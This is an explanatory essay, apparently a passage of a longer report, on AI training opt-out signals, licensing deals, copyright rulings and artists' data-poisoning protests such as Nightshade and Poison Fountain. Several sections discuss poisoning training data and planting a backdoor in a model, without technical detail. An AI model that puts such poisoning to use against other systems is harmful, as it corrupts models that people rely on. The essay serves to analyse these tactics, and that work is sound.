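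The signal has no official status. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and that people submit more than a thousand a year. One of the task force's working groups has spent nearly two years on its own system of AI preferences. The group has mostly agreed on what "AI training" and "search" mean but is still arguing about other uses, such as looking up pages to answer a question. Its August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), says that it doesn't "ensure that preferences are followed".

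Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called the signal "window dressing". The companies haven't promised to stop buying pages from other scrapers or using Common Crawl, so a page could still reach them indirectly. Abu-Fadel also reports that only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests across some 50 publishers' sites, or roughly a thousand a day for each site, which is often enough for the crawlers to have each site's current rules. The figure doesn't show whether they obeyed those rules.

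An illustrator who posts a picture on someone else's website can't edit that site's robots.txt file. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, her refusal would override the platform's permission if she could attach it to the picture in a form that companies recognise, because the stricter preference wins. But the draft also says a contract would probably override both. If the platform has sold a licence to an AI company, and its terms of service allow the sale, her refusal may have no effect.

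An illustrator who refuses to let AI companies train on her pictures can also lose readers. Google will apply the opt-out signal to the pages its Gemini chatbot looks up when answering, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. She might therefore disappear from Gemini's answers too, even if she only wanted to keep her pictures out of training.

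### Opting out in Europe and Britain

In the EU, a copyright owner's refusal has legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysis by computer), unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for science even if the owner objects. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

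An artist's clear refusal can fail legally if it isn't machine-readable. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, which compiled the image collection that Nightshade's makers studied. The picture agency that displayed his photo had banned automated copying in its written terms. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against him, partly because software in 2021 couldn't be expected to understand such a ban. A common machine-readable signal would help artists like him, but only against copying that happens after they start using it.

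The UK government proposed a similar opt-out in December 2024. Of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations that answered its online questionnaire, 88% wanted to require companies to get a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's plan. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. UK copyright law has no general exception for commercial training, but that protects artists only if the training happens in the UK. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI because it couldn't show that Stable Diffusion had been trained there.

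### Charging at the door

Website owners can also charge AI crawlers' operators for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a service that sets a price for each page and withholds the page if the operator won't pay. Unlike robots.txt, this doesn't rely on the operator's cooperation, although a crawler that passes as an ordinary visitor can still get the page for free.

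Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read. The owner can charge each time a crawler visits, or each time an AI tool uses a page in an answer. Reddit and Yahoo backed the standard when it launched in September 2025. Like robots.txt, RSL states terms but relies on something else, such as a blocking service or a court, to enforce them.

Some of the newest licensing money pays for AI search, not training. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers when AI search tools use their work (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). A collective saves small sites from negotiating alone, but it may pay them very little. For example, if a $10 million fund covered 50 million uses, each use would earn 20 cents,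 and an illustrator whose pages were used 300 times a year would get $60.

### What the $1.5 billion was for

The largest payment to creators so far came from a lawsuit. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which under US law allows some copying without permission. He ruled that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

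Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The lawyers' fees of $101 million take about $210 per book. Some authors objected that the sum was too small or that the settlement wrongly excluded people, and others withdrew to pursue their own cases.

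Anthropic paid $3,000 a book for having taken pirated copies, not for training on them. Alsup also ruled that the company could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which would have given the authors at most their usual royalty on a new copy. If a crawler copied an illustrator's heron from her public website, she can't rely on the piracy ruling, and the settlement covers only books.

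Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. He said the authors had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books, and that other authors might win with better evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the facts in front of the judge.

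The first appeals ruling on AI training went the other way, though the case was rather different. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. It trained the engine on about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judges' opinions. The people who wrote the questions drew on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and the trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court on 29 September, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, that the use wasn't fair because Ross wanted to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

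An illustrator could argue that her pictures are more creative than headnotes and that an image generator competes with her for commissions. The generator's maker would reply that Ross's engine only returned passages that judges had written, whereas a generator makes new pictures. The court noted this difference itself, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as unsettled in early November.

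Licences may affect who wins copyright lawsuits. The law firm FKKS notes that the trial judge in the Ross case counted lost opportunities to license data as harm to Thomson Reuters. On that view, each licence sold makes unlicensed copying look more harmful. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument, and Chhabria thought it circular, because an owner loses a licence fee only if the law required a licence.

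### The cheque goes to the publisher

Licensing may do little for creators if someone else owns or controls their work. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and the company decided whether to sign. Reporters don't own what they write as employees, and many freelancers have signed their rights away. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, but the people who wrote the posts get none of that money.

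In 2024 the parent company of Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to the academic publisher's books and articles for an initial $10 million. Some authors complained that nobody had told them or let them refuse. Later that year HarperCollins agreed a three-year licence for some of its non-fiction, but it asked each author first and offered them $2,500 a book, half of the fee. Daniel Kibblesmith, a children's author, said he'd probably do it for a billion dollars and turned the offer down.

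Picture and music companies fall somewhere between the two. Shutterstock, which has licensed its picture library to OpenAI, pays contributors from a fund and lets them opt out of future datasets. Universal and Warner settled with the music generator Udio in late 2025 and agreed to license their recordings to it. Warner also settled with Udio's rival Suno, promising that its artists could decide whether new AI music used their voices, names and compositions, but unsigned musicians were not party to these deals.

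An unwanted licence can even provoke sabotage, as when Stack Overflow users defaced their answers over the site's deal with OpenAI.

### What creators say they want

Later surveys in Britain have found the same wish for permission and payment as the Glaze survey did. DACS, which collects royalties for artists, surveyed about 1,000 artists and artists' representatives for a January 2024 report, and 84% said they would sign up for a scheme that paid them when AI used their work.

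A University of Cambridge survey in 2025 covered 258 published novelists and 74 other people in the book trade. Of these, 86% preferred an opt-in, under which companies would need permission first, and 48% wanted a writers' union or society to handle the licences. 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out if the law allowed training by default.

These answers are more compatible than they might seem. Opting out makes sense when the alternative is to give the work away, so the 93% includes people who would sell. But price can't explain every refusal, and none of the figures separates people who want to be paid from those who would refuse any offer. People who feel strongly are also more likely to answer surveys like these.

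Credit is the hardest demand to meet. A magazine can print an illustrator's name under her drawing of a heron, but an image generator's developer can't reliably say which training pictures a new heron came from, because training adjusts the same internal numbers in response to millions of pictures. Publishing a list of everyone whose work was in the training data would give artists some recognition, but readers couldn't use it to connect a particular picture with a particular name.

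### When poison raises the price

Nightshade's makers hope that poison will push developers towards licences. Whether it can depends on what a developer saves by buying one. Suppose an association of illustrators offers a developer a million pictures. The most the developer should pay is:

$$P_{\max} = \min\big(V,\ L + \Delta C + \Delta D\big)$$

V is what the pictures are worth to the developer, and L is the expected legal cost of using them without permission. ΔC is the cleaning cost that a licence would save, and ΔD is the expected poisoning damage that it would prevent. The developer would pay no more than V for a licence because it can always leave the pictures out.

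In this invented example, the pictures are worth $3 million, and the developer sees a 10% chance of losing $20 million in court if it takes them, so L is $2 million. The figures below are also invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Legal cost | Cleaning saved | Damage avoided | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Illustrators poison their public copies and give buyers clean ones | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
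| The same, but a cheap program removes nearly all the poison | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Strangers spread poison across the open web | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, the savings total $3.5 million, but the developer would go without the pictures rather than pay more than $3 million. Even so, poison has raised the value of the association's licence by half. The third row shows roughly what LightShed, the program that recognises and removes the artists' alterations, could do to Nightshade.

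The last row describes a service such as Poison Fountain. The developer may face the same $1.5 million in cleaning and damage, but paying the illustrators wouldn't reduce that cost, because the developer still needs the rest of the web. The illustrators' bargaining position therefore doesn't improve, and they may be worse off if the developer covers the extra cost from its budget for licences.

Licensed data can also contain poison that was posted on the open web. A company that pays Reddit for its posts may receive r/poisonai's rabies stories among them. Buying clean originals from an artist would not protect a company from poisoned copies that fans have reposted.

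These sums depend heavily on the law. If courts made unlicensed training so risky that L rose to $10 million, the developer would pay the full $3 million with or without poison. If they declared all such training lawful, L would be zero, and the illustrators could charge up to $1.5 million with poison and nothing without it. Poison is therefore most useful to artists where the law protects them least, as when a model copies their style. Buyers would also want proof that the copies sold as clean contain no poison, which would be awkward to get from sellers known for poisoning pictures.

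A single illustrator has almost no power in this model because a developer with hundreds of millions of pictures barely notices if her 200 are missing. Owners have more power together, and they may not need to poison data to use it. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* that in October 2026 Meta delayed new commercial terms by a month after publishers jointly objected to how it used their content. The concession was small, but Meta knew who was objecting and what they wanted.

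### Three grievances, three answers

Licensing can resolve the complaint about taking work without consent or payment if the artists themselves can refuse and the money reaches them. A fair offer can also weaken a protest that needs thousands of participants, even if it doesn't satisfy all of them. In the earlier dragon example, the attack had 20,000 poisoned pictures and needed about 12,500. If two in five of the artists stopped, 12,000 pictures would remain and the attack would probably fail.

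Licensing is less likely to satisfy artists who fear for their jobs. An illustrator might earn $60 a year from a licence and lose commissions to the image generator her work helped to train. She could reasonably accept the money and still object.

If a site owner objects to the cost of crawler traffic, a developer could address the complaint by spacing out its requests, not fetching unchanged pages again, or paying for the pages it takes. At a tenth of a cent a page, the developer would owe $40 for 40,000 pages, which might cover a small site's bandwidth. The shared training signal may not help much because it governs what a company does with a page, so a crawler that also gathers pages for search can keep visiting as often as before.

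Neither consent nor licensing addresses the stated aim of Poison Fountain's makers, which is to damage machine intelligence. They aren't selling anything, and in their view a model trained entirely on licensed books would threaten humanity just as much. Better data might make the model more capable, and licence income would give publishers a reason to want AI companies to prosper. A binding halt to AI development might satisfy Poison Fountain's makers, but website owners can't secure one through the terms they set for crawlers.

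Some of the people who pass on Poison Fountain's pages may have joined for other reasons. A site owner who was only tired of paying for crawler traffic might leave once crawlers stopped making excessive requests, and fewer sites would then pass on the pages. But the developer could continue with the remaining sites, which might still be enough to plant a backdoor. Licensing is therefore least likely to stop the kind of protest that needs the fewest people to do serious harm.

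### Has anyone stopped?

There is no good evidence that poisoning has fallen where licences have been introduced. Poison Fountain appeared in the winter after RSL's launch and the preliminary approval of the Anthropic settlement. Those steps didn't prevent it, but its makers had never asked for licences, so we can learn little else from the timing. The clearest case of a licence affecting sabotage is Stack Overflow, where the licence provoked it.

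Zhang and colleagues have the most useful data so far because the Reddit posts they collected are dated. A researcher could count the posts about cloaking and poisoning before and after each big licensing deal. However, this would only measure talk, and any drop may come from people getting bored with a tool. The collection also ends four and a half months before the shared signal appeared.

Blocking is an even less reliable measure, because licensing can increase it. A newspaper that sells its archive to one company has a new reason to shut out the others, who might otherwise get the same articles free. Paid crawling also works only if the site blocks crawlers that don't pay. A newspaper that blocks more crawlers after a deal might therefore be content and protecting its sales.

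A better test would compare two similar art websites, one of which starts paying artists and letting them refuse to have their work used for training. Researchers could run a detector such as LightShed over new uploads to both. Suppose the share of altered pictures fell from 4% to 2% on the site that paid and from 4% to 3% on the other. Half of the fall on the paying site would have happened anyway, and the offer might account for the remaining percentage point. The researchers would have to check that artists who cloak their work hadn't moved from one site to the other.

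For website owners, the equivalent would be a count of sites using Poison Fountain before and after crawler operators changed their behaviour, which the service's developer could probably estimate from its records. Researchers could also ask protesters directly what offer, if any, would make them stop. Nobody has reported asking this of the Reddit users who say they have used anti-AI tools.
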